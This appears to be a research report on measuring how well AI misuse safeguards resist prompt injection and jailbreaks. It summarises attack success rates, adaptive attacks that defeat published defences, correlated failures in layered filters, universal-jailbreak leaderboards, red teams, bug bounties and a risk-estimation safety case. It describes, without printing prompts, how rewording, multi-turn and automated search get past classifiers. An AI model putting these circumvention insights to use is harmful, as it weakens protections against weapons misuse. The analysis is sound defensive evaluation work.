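Even simply making more attempts raises an attacker's chance of success. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time, so Opus 5's failures probably cluster in a few weak scenarios.

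Attacks succeed more often over several turns of conversation than in a single prompt. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. It found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked about equally safe on single prompts, which succeeded 2.19% and 2.74% of the time, but multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

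Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts. An attacker can always stop after one message, so allowing more messages can't have made these models safer. The two sets of attacks probably differed in other ways too, and those differences may also explain some of the rise in the other models' rates.

He, Wang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven published defences against prompt injection in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). They mainly attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, as it carried out simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The fixed attacks came with the benchmark, while the adaptive attacks came from six automated programs that used the outcome of each attempt to revise the next. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack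 of each type.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | A classifier screens what the agent reads | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | A second, hidden run of the agent exposes suspicious behaviour | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training teaches the model to ignore instructions in what it reads | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| Mean of all seven defences | | 21.7% | 41.8% |

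The two columns use different cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, and they chose cases where a simple attack had already worked on the undefended model. Compared with having no defence, PIGuard cut the success of fixed attacks by 88% and that of adaptive attacks by 13%. For MetaSecAlign, the cuts were 90% and 57%. The choice of cases can't easily explain these drops, because each one compares a defended model with the undefended model in the first row on the same cases. The adaptive figures are still rough, since 50% means 20 cases out of 40.

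PIGuard did worst of the three. On average, the six adaptive attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time against it, slightly more than the 32.1% with no defence. He et al. explain that defences like these judge whether a text resembles a known attack, so an attacker can evade them by changing the wording while keeping the same goal.

In prompt injection, the user is honest, so a defence can check the agent's actions against what the user asked for. A safeguard against misuse has no trustworthy request to compare with, so these percentages don't apply to it. But adaptive attacks do seem to weaken defences in general. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past most of them over 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

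### Layers that fail together

Developers usually respond to an imperfect safeguard by adding another. Suppose a filter and a model's refusal training each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%, or 10 requests in 1,000. If they miss the same requests, the second layer adds nothing and 100 in 1,000 still get through. In general, let $m_i$ be the share of harmful requests that layer $i$ misses. Counting each miss as 1 and each block as 0, the layer's results have standard deviation $s_i = \sqrt{m_i - m_i^2}$, and

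$$
P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2
$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With both rates at 10%, this is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, and 0.6 gives 6.4%. The second layer still helps at any correlation below 1, but multiplying the two miss rates overstates how much.

This applies only when either layer can block a request by itself. In the two-stage design that Anthropic uses for Fable, the powerful classifier receives only the requests that a lightweight probe forwards, so the probe has to be very sensitive. A request gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage missed 10% of harmful requests and the misses were independent, 19% would get through.

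Few people have measured whether safeguards fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, from August 2026, attempts this for seven safeguards around two small, old models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The researchers separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared weak requests.** An attacker works on each safeguard separately, with a different prompt for each. The researchers ask whether the same harmful requests get through every time.
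- **Shared failure on one prompt.** Both safeguards see the identical prompt. This is the $\rho$ in the formula.
- **What gets past the whole stack.** The attacker works against all the safeguards at once, as a real attacker would.

Two safeguards can be weak against the same requests yet rarely fail on the same prompt, because a prompt built to pass one may fail at the next. Neither the overlap in weak requests nor how often both fail on the same prompt predicts what an attacker can achieve against the full stack of safeguards, because some safeguards change the prompt that later ones receive.

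To check whether safeguards fail on the same requests, the researchers first ran the same automated attack several times on Vicuna with no safeguards. It succeeded on largely the same requests each time, with a correlation of 0.62. Of the 21 pairs of safeguards, five had correlations above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, much less than the variation between the baseline runs. Some requests are easier to get answered, and accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation among the pairs that didn't include the strongest safeguard. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a special weakness. It also doesn't show that they are independent, since independent safeguards would have a correlation near zero.

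The results for the whole stack matter more to a developer. In every comparison precise enough to judge, the stack let through more attacks than estimated from tests of single safeguards. It also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%. One safeguard, a guard model that classifies prompts and replies, accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. It cut the rate from 74% to 3%, while the next best safeguard lowered it only to 65% and the other five made no clear difference.

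The models are far weaker than current ones, and the automated grading was noisy. A human who relabelled a sample found more successful attacks than the grader had, but the conclusion about pairs didn't change. Layering newer safeguards might work better, but a developer would have to attack the assembled system to find out.

### A hundredfold difference between products

Heavily tuned safeguards can hold up against attacks their builders didn't choose. The best comparative evidence comes from Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, who tested four leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, from which the researchers drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer composed another 500.

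The team ran all 1,500 attacks on each model in three rounds, dropping attacks that did poorly. The last round used 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
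|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The last figure comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on what this random search would cost if a universal jailbreak exists, not what FAR.AI spent on each model. By the rule of three, if 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. All the prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

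Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed its own layers that July. The comparison was, if anything, slightly harder on Fable 5 and Sol, the two models that withstood the attacks. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and the team first screened these two at a medium reasoning setting but ran the other two at their highest. Tests of the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier had also found no universal jailbreaks.

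FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if these publicly known kinds of attack, or easily found combinations of them, can't reliably get dangerous help from it. Timm and colleagues call this a minimum because other developers already use defences that would meet it, so failing shows that a developer has fallen behind its peers. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch post, states that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety" and that FAR.AI held some attacks back.

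The standard also leaves out adaptive attacks, which were too expensive to run across so many requests. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test is therefore good at finding weak safeguards but much less informative about the strength of the best ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team, working with most of the leading developers, broke every frontier model it tested, though the effort required kept growing.

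The test may also have missed weaknesses in Fable 5 and Sol for two reasons. The automated grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had labelled. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69%, below the 75% mark. Timm and colleagues reasonably reply that this doesn't change the ranking, but it does make a count of zero less reliable. The team also sent only chat messages and gave the models no tools, so the result doesn't cover long computer tasks, where the UK institute had begun to make progress against Fable.

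Other comparisons partly agree. The security company F5 also ranked Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest when they entered its index, according to its *AI Insights August 2026* (2026). The AI safety company Gray Swan later launched a tracker covering newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

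### Attacks of a new kind

A developer can find out whether tuning made a safeguard robust or only fitted it to the test by trying new kinds of attack. Let $r_{\text{known}}$ be the failure rate on new prompts of the kinds used for tuning, and $r_{\text{new}}$ the failure rate on kinds the builders never saw. If both are low, the safeguard has learned something general. If $r_{\text{known}}$ is low but $r_{\text{new}}$ is high, it has learned to recognise particular kinds of attack.

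A developer has to split attack prompts into training and test sets by kind of attack. If the developer pools 1,000 prompts of ten kinds and sets aside 200 at random for testing, the 200 will contain the same ten kinds. A classifier that has learned to recognise all ten will do well on the test but may still fail on an eleventh kind.

In the study of layered safeguards, one filter at a single setting blocked all 100 prompts from one kind of attack and none of the 100 from another. Even the strong guard model let through 3% of one kind and 19% of another, although the second attack had only a thirtieth of the first's search budget.

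He and colleagues tested the same thing during training. They trained Qwen3-4B on attacks generated by an adaptive program, most of which were variations on two templates. The average success rate of five kinds of attack absent from training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. However, the rate for one of the five rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a new adaptive search succeeded in 40.0% of cases. He and colleagues describe this as a failure to improve robustness to new attacks, but their average shows that the model did improve, though much less than its score on familiar attacks suggested.

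They then rewarded the attack program for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding, and trained the defender to check each action against the user's request. Attack success on the five unseen kinds fell to 2.9%, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). The defence also did better than MetaSecAlign on two other benchmarks without further training. These results suggest that training on attacks can produce real robustness if the attacks are varied enough. But the defence's developers also chose and ran the tests, as did the developers of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

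Such a test also needs many kinds of attack, for the same reason that a developer may learn little more from 1,000 variations on 50 templates than from 50 prompts. Even if a safeguard holds against ten unseen kinds drawn at random from all kinds, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure against 26% of all kinds, since $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05.

Testers also can't easily be sure that an attack is new to a model's developers. Timm and colleagues adapted public methods instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate online. The clean results for Fable 5 and Sol are therefore evidence that the models resist new versions and combinations of known methods, and Anthropic and OpenAI could have studied those known methods beforehand.

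Publishing a test also makes its attacks familiar to developers. Before release, FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted report, and Timm and colleagues suggest that their method could generate data for improving safeguards. A model that passes Version 1.0 of the standard next year may have trained on similar attacks, so its pass will be weaker evidence than Fable 5's was. A similar doubt applies to F5's index. A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third. xAI may have built much better safeguards since Grok 4.5, or it may have learned what the index measures, and the ranking can't show which.

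## Hidden test sets, new red teams and bug bounties

A developer has three ways to test a safeguard with attacks that couldn't have been used to tune it. It can hide some test prompts from the team that builds the safeguards, bring in attackers who have never worked on its products, or offer outsiders money for jailbreaks. Each method guards against a different kind of overfitting, and each becomes less informative with repeated use.

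### Hidden test sets

A held-out test set can detect different weaknesses depending on how the developer separates it from the training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) kept certain attack techniques and text transformations out of the data that trained Anthropic's first classifiers, then used them to build 5,681 test attacks. The guarded model refused over 95% of these attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the successor system on about 7,000 exchanges, all from human testers whose work had never gone into training. A classifier that had only learned the habits of particular testers would do badly on this test set.

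Both groups then made some choices using test data. Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' cutoffs to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers using the weight that minimised attack success on the test set. This probably inflated the scores very little, because tuning one or two numbers can't overfit much to thousands of prompts, and equal weights for the paired classifiers did almost as well. But a developer that holds its own test set can easily start tuning on it, even after separating the data carefully.

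An outside holder of the test set, such as a government institute, removes that temptation if it runs the prompts itself and reports only a pass or a fail for an agreed number of attempts. This limit on feedback is similar to the idea behind the reusable holdout.

Hidden prompts can still leak. Most commercial models run on computers that the developer controls, so a single test run can leave every prompt in the developer's logs, where staff could read them or an automated system could collect them as training data. The holder can ask the developer to promise to delete the logs, but can't easily check that it did. Prompts can also leak if the experts who write them also advise on the safeguards. It is safest to assume that prompts are no longer hidden after one run. The holder can then write new ones for the next run and give the old ones to the developer as regression tests.

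Keeping a test set secret doesn't help if it contains only attacks that its writers could think of. When Sharma and colleagues ran their automated attacks, no single transformation got answers to all ten of their questions about chemical weapons, which they took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by the same technique, again on chemical weapons, and within a week someone had found a universal jailbreak. The successful strategies were mostly known types of attack that participants had adjusted to this system until they worked.

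Results also depend on which questions are asked. In Anthropic's first bounty, testers got the hardest of ten questions answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, explains that companies have invested in protecting models against a subset of misuse requests, so a model can look robust in its system card while people online quickly get it to produce other harmful text. A hidden set focused on the best-protected subjects will make the whole product look safer than it is.

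A clean result on a hidden test set means that the safeguard probably holds against the kinds of attack the set's holder knew about when it wrote the set, on the subjects it chose.

### Returning testers and new ones

Unlike a list of prompts, a red team can adapt to what the safeguards do. How good its results are as evidence depends partly on whether the team has attacked the same company's safeguards before.

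Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a long collaboration in which CAISI, the US testing centre, and UK AISI each tested several successive versions of the company's classifiers. Anthropic gave them models with no protection, full protection and levels in between, along with design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. At critical stages, the teams talked every day.

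The testers found several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, some before deployment and some after. Anthropic patched individual weaknesses and redesigned the safeguards in response to one jailbreak. Testers also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal, and Anthropic said it was using the result to strengthen its defences.

This is a good way to build a safeguard, but it makes the team's later results harder to interpret. Each finding went into the next version, so the testers were increasingly attacking a system that Anthropic had adjusted to their methods. If they take longer to get past the next version, the safeguard may be stronger in general, or Anthropic may only have closed the routes that this team tends to try.

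New testers don't have this problem, but they have to spend their first hours learning how the system works, and they may miss flaws that take months of familiarity to find. Anthropic concluded that sustained work with the same experts uncovers more complex weaknesses. A developer can learn more by having a returning team and a new team attack the same finished version. If the new team breaks it faster, the developer has probably fitted its safeguards to the returning team. A slower result may only reflect the new team's inexperience.

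Developers and governments often report red-team results as the time needed to find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak the later one on requests about biological misuse. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. By late November 2026, the institute's blog listed no newer trend for safeguards.

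In spring 2026, the institute's red team got past the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. In June, the team took a few hours to get single answers from Fable 5 and about two more days to get several steps of an attack.

These figures don't form a single series, because the 40-fold rise concerns biology and one pair of models, while the spring and June figures concern cybersecurity. Davies has said that his team needs about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others'. Comparing one company's weakly protected model with another's strongly protected one would therefore show a tenfold rise even if neither company had improved anything.

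The team's tools also change. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When reporters visited, its testers used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave dangerous answers about anthrax. Such tools take time to build but make later attacks much quicker, so testers may break a new model's safeguards quickly because of earlier work on other models. If breaking them takes a long time despite better tools, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards improved.

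By the time of its 2025 report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. If another team finds none, attackers with similar skill, access and time would probably fail too. The developer should publish the team's skill, access and time along with the result, because "no jailbreak found" could describe an afternoon's work by newcomers or a month's work by experts.

### What the bounties found

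A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. It can bring in hundreds of people with methods that neither the developer nor its regular testers would think of.

Anthropic held its first bounty on the classifiers with HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active over two months. They tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

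The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers required similar detail, no report contained more than five sufficient answers. Several of the best reports exploited the automated grader more than the safeguards, for example with very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

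However, this version of the safeguards withstood the first bounty partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive to sell. The February 2025 public demo tested a more practical version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

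Later bounties tested four designs that led to Anthropic's current system. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
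| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Two stages with a probe (production) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The production system had the lowest rate, but it also received the fewest attempts. If it were as easy to break as the oldest system, there would still be about a 15% chance that it had at most one of the two systems' 14 combined finds. The bounty's rules and questions also changed over time. The trend is probably real, since the designs address known weaknesses, but the figures for the newest system alone are too small to prove it.

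A bug bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. The bounty on the two-stage system produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same safeguards, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The number of universal jailbreaks found also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, but they report that the bounty found none because no attack answered all eight. The bounty's single high-risk find on the production system answered at least six, so it counts as universal under their definition and would also meet the 75% mark used in FAR.AI's leaderboard.

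Cyber bounties have even less settled definitions. The severity scale Anthropic drafted after the Fable 5 suspension rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. The Frontier Model Forum published a similar draft in November 2026, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware) describes it as a work in progress.

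Both drafts measure a jailbreak against what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to judge harm, but a company could report fewer serious jailbreaks each year simply because other tools got better, without improving its safeguards.

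OpenAI has disclosed much less about its bounties. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes but required that the prompt not trigger moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and limited testing to the Codex desktop application. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

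These announcements give no participant numbers, hours or results. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, which under the 2025 ChatGPT agent terms covered every prompt and finding. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone won, or whether OpenAI raised the prize to attract more effort. The bounties may well have improved OpenAI's safeguards, but they give the public almost no evidence of how strong those safeguards are.

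### Reading a clean bounty

Suppose attackers of a given skill find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that they find none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the rule of three gives the highest plausible rate, with hours in place of prompts:

$$
\lambda = \frac{3}{T}
$$

Attackers spent over 1,000 hours in Anthropic's bounty before the launch of Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This is compatible with a rate of up to 3 per 1,000 hours, at which 10,000 hours of equally skilled attack could yield up to 30, but also with a much lower rate. A 1,000-hour bounty would find none 90% of the time if attackers needed 10,000 hours on average for each jailbreak, and 37% of the time if they needed only 1,000.

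The same calculation for Anthropic's other bounties, using an exact formula for the demo because it had one find, gives these upper bounds.

| Bounty | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest plausible rate per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | 4,720 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Public demo (2025) | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Production successor (2026) | 1,736 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Fable 5, before launch (2026) | over 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |

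The demo, in which someone did find a universal jailbreak, has a lower upper bound than two of the clean bounties, because participants spent more hours on it. A clean result from a short bounty can therefore be weaker evidence of safety than a find in a long one. (The successor counts as clean here only if a universal jailbreak must answer all eight questions.)

These bounds assume that every hour is equally productive, that bounty hunters are as skilled as the attackers who matter, and that they report what they find. Let $s$ be the share of hours worked by people with the relevant skill, and $q$ the chance that such a person reports a jailbreak after finding one. If the other participants have no chance of success, the bound becomes

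$$
\lambda = \frac{3}{s\,q\,T}
$$

If skilled people contributed a quarter of the 1,000 hours and half of them would report a universal jailbreak they found, skilled attackers could be finding 24 per 1,000 hours, eight times the original bound.

The demo gives some evidence on skill, since 4 of 339 participants got through all eight questions. On the oldest of the four systems in the later bounties, the four jailbreaks that got answers to every question took an average of 27 hours to find. On the next system, the only such jailbreak took 100 hours. If most finds come after days of work by one person, a developer learns very little from 1,000 hours spread over 200 people, at five hours each. The prototype's participants averaged about 26 hours. To make hours comparable, a developer would need to publish how many people worked for more than, say, 40 hours.

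Pay affects who takes part. Anthropic's payouts came to about $20 per hour of work on the prototype and $15 on the demo. Experienced security specialists can earn much more, so a bounty mostly attracts people who enjoy the challenge, want recognition or think they are unusually likely to win. Sharma and colleagues point out that participants earned the payout once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They therefore had no financial reason to look for a more powerful attack.

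The best attackers have other reasons not to take part. Anthropic's standing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, at the company's sole discretion. Participants may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A hacker whose reputation depends on public feats therefore does better to post a jailbreak online, as the hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 did, than to report it under these rules. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak to cause harm, or to sell it to someone who does, has no reason to report it at any price a company is likely to offer.

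Other conditions make the bound too pessimistic. Anthropic described its system to participants in the first bounty and told them which of their answers had succeeded, so they could improve their attacks. In the demo, an automated grader gave immediate feedback. A real attacker trying to make a weapon may find out that an answer was wrong only after trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the demo's classifiers unchanged for the week, while in normal use it could update them and investigate anyone who set them off repeatedly. If these advantages doubled the participants' speed, the bound for real attackers would be half as high.

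Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues used two attacks that got past the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who finds a jailbreak may therefore get a weaker model than the one in the developer's capability tests. Developers shouldn't rely on this loss of capability, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could preserve more of the model's ability.

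A bug bounty that nobody wins is also evidence only about the kinds of attack it rewards. For example, the narrow bypass that led the US government to suspend Fable 5 three days after launch would not have won a prize for a universal jailbreak.

### Combining the three

A developer can use each method where it is strongest if it keeps the testing that improves a safeguard separate from the testing that measures it. One workable order is this:

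1. Before tuning begins, an outside holder writes the hidden prompts, covering many kinds of attack by many authors. The developer publishes the pass mark, the number of attempts it may make and the hours its bounty must reach.
2. During tuning, a returning red team gets full access, and the developer trains on everything it finds.
3. The developer freezes the model, classifiers and cutoffs. The holder runs the hidden prompts and reports a pass or a fail.
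4. A red team that has never attacked the company's safeguards works on the frozen system for a fixed number of hours, with the same documents and classifier scores as the returning team. The returning team attacks the same version for comparison.
5. The developer opens a bounty on the frozen system and afterwards publishes the hours, the number of participants and every find by severity.
6. If any of these tests reveals a serious weakness, the developer fixes it and repeats steps 3 to 5 with fresh prompts and another new team.

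A round of all three tests would cost roughly $225,000 before platform fees, computing and staff time, so money isn't the main obstacle. The UK institute pays its specialists up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), or roughly $108 an hour. At that rate, 500 hours of writing hidden prompts would cost $54,000, and two teams of four people working for two weeks would cost about $69,000. A 5,000-hour bounty at the $20 an hour that Anthropic's prototype programme paid would add $100,000. CAISI, which The New York Times reported would receive about $10 million in 2026, could afford around 40 such rounds if it spent the money on nothing else.

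Halving the bound requires twice as many hours, so tightening it quickly becomes expensive. A budget of $20 an hour is also too low for expert effort. Paying the specialist rate for all 5,000 hours would cost about $540,000, though fewer hours from experts may reveal more than many hours from casual participants.

Time is the harder constraint. Anthropic's first bounty took two months to collect 4,720 hours, and less than three months passed between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A developer that ran a full bounty before every release would often finish testing one model when the next was ready. It would also have to start again whenever it changed a cutoff, because the completed testing would apply to the old version. A reasonable compromise is to require the hidden set and the new red team before release, then run the bounty on the live product, as Anthropic does by giving participants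 free access to its current model and classifiers. Outsiders may then discover a serious weakness while customers are using the system, so the developer needs monitoring and a way to restrict access quickly.

The supply of testers is limited too. A red team is new to a developer only the first time they work together, and the UK institute, one of the largest government bodies doing this work, has about 100 employees across all its research. Developers could rotate the available teams between companies so that each team spends most of its time on safeguards it hasn't helped to tune.

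## From a safeguard test to an estimate of risk

Red teams and bounties measure how hard it is to get past a safeguard. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm would follow, and the same test result can be consistent with very different amounts of harm. Suppose skilled testers need four hours to find a jailbreak. That may be plenty of protection if hardly anyone wants to misuse the model, most of those people would give up after an afternoon, and the developer fixes each jailbreak within a day. It is almost no protection if the jailbreak soon appears on a public forum and the model can do a specialist's work.

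An estimate of risk therefore needs answers to six questions.

| Question | Main source of the answer |
|---|---|
| How many people try to cause this harm in a year? | Past cases and expert judgment |
| How long do they keep trying before they give up? | Expert judgment |
| How long does it take to get past the safeguards? | Red teams and bounties |
| How long does a bypass work before the developer closes it? | Tests of monitoring and patching |
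| How much does the model help someone who gets through? | Capability tests without safeguards |
| How much damage does one success do? | Past disasters and expert judgment |

Tests of the AI system address only the middle questions, from how long a bypass takes to how much help it gives. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) similarly argue that capability benchmarks measure knowledge reliably but are poor guides to real-world risk.

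### What the institute and the industry recommend

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions. "Users are not allowed to do this" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing this".
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful output, some keep that person out, and some keep the others working over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope.
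3. Gather evidence from red teams, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers.

The fifth step is the hard one because the five steps don't include a way to calculate how much evidence is sufficient. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this gap by examining which measurements of a safeguard should correspond to which level of risk.

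Company practice has the same gap. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members first check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable. They test each safeguard separately to find its weaknesses, and test them together to find failures that appear only in combination. They consider how easily someone could get around the safeguards, whether one would catch what another misses, and how performance changes between deployments. But the Forum describes no common scale for residual risk, and only some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring ways to estimate it from safeguard tests.

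### A worked safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives an explicit calculation for getting from a safeguard test to an estimate of risk. It imagines a developer whose capability tests show that its assistant could help with some large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards, rather than a lack of capability, keep the expected harm below a numerical threshold $T$ that it has set. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.

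Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get as many answered as possible. A grader marks each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards. This gives a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours spent to requests answered. Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their clock. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

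Clymer and colleagues also try to prevent the test from overstating how well the safeguards work. The developer hires testers for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them for success and gives them no shares in the company. To keep the safeguards from overfitting to the testers' strategies, the developer doesn't train on their attacks, except through the routine patching that customers' jailbreaks would also trigger.

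The calculation then combines three sets of inputs:

- **From threat experts:** the number of attempts per year $a$, the damage per success $D$, the distribution $f_T(t)$ of the time attackers are willing to spend, and the chance $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ of succeeding in time $t$ without the assistant.
- **From capability tests:** the chance of success $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ with the unsafeguarded assistant, and the number of useful requests $Q$ an attacker makes per unit of time.
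- **From the safeguard test:** the time $E(r)$ it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards.

For each situation $x$ (no assistant, an unsafeguarded one, or a safeguarded one), the expected annual harm is

$$
R_x = a\,D \int_0^\infty p_x(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt
$$

The safeguarded curve is the unsafeguarded curve with a delay added:

$$
p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)
$$

An attacker who needs $r$ answers reaches the same chance of success as before, but $E(r)$ later. By then, some attackers have given up. The output is $U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$, the annual harm that the assistant adds.

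As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a job takes 20 weeks with the unsafeguarded model and 50 weeks with no model, and that the share of attackers who persist for at least $t$ weeks is $e^{-t/10}$.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Share of attackers who finish |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 13.5% |
| Safeguards cost 10 weeks | 30 | 5.0% |
| Safeguards cost 20 weeks | 40 | 1.8% |
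| Safeguards cost 30 weeks | 50 | 0.7% |
| No model | 50 | 0.7% |
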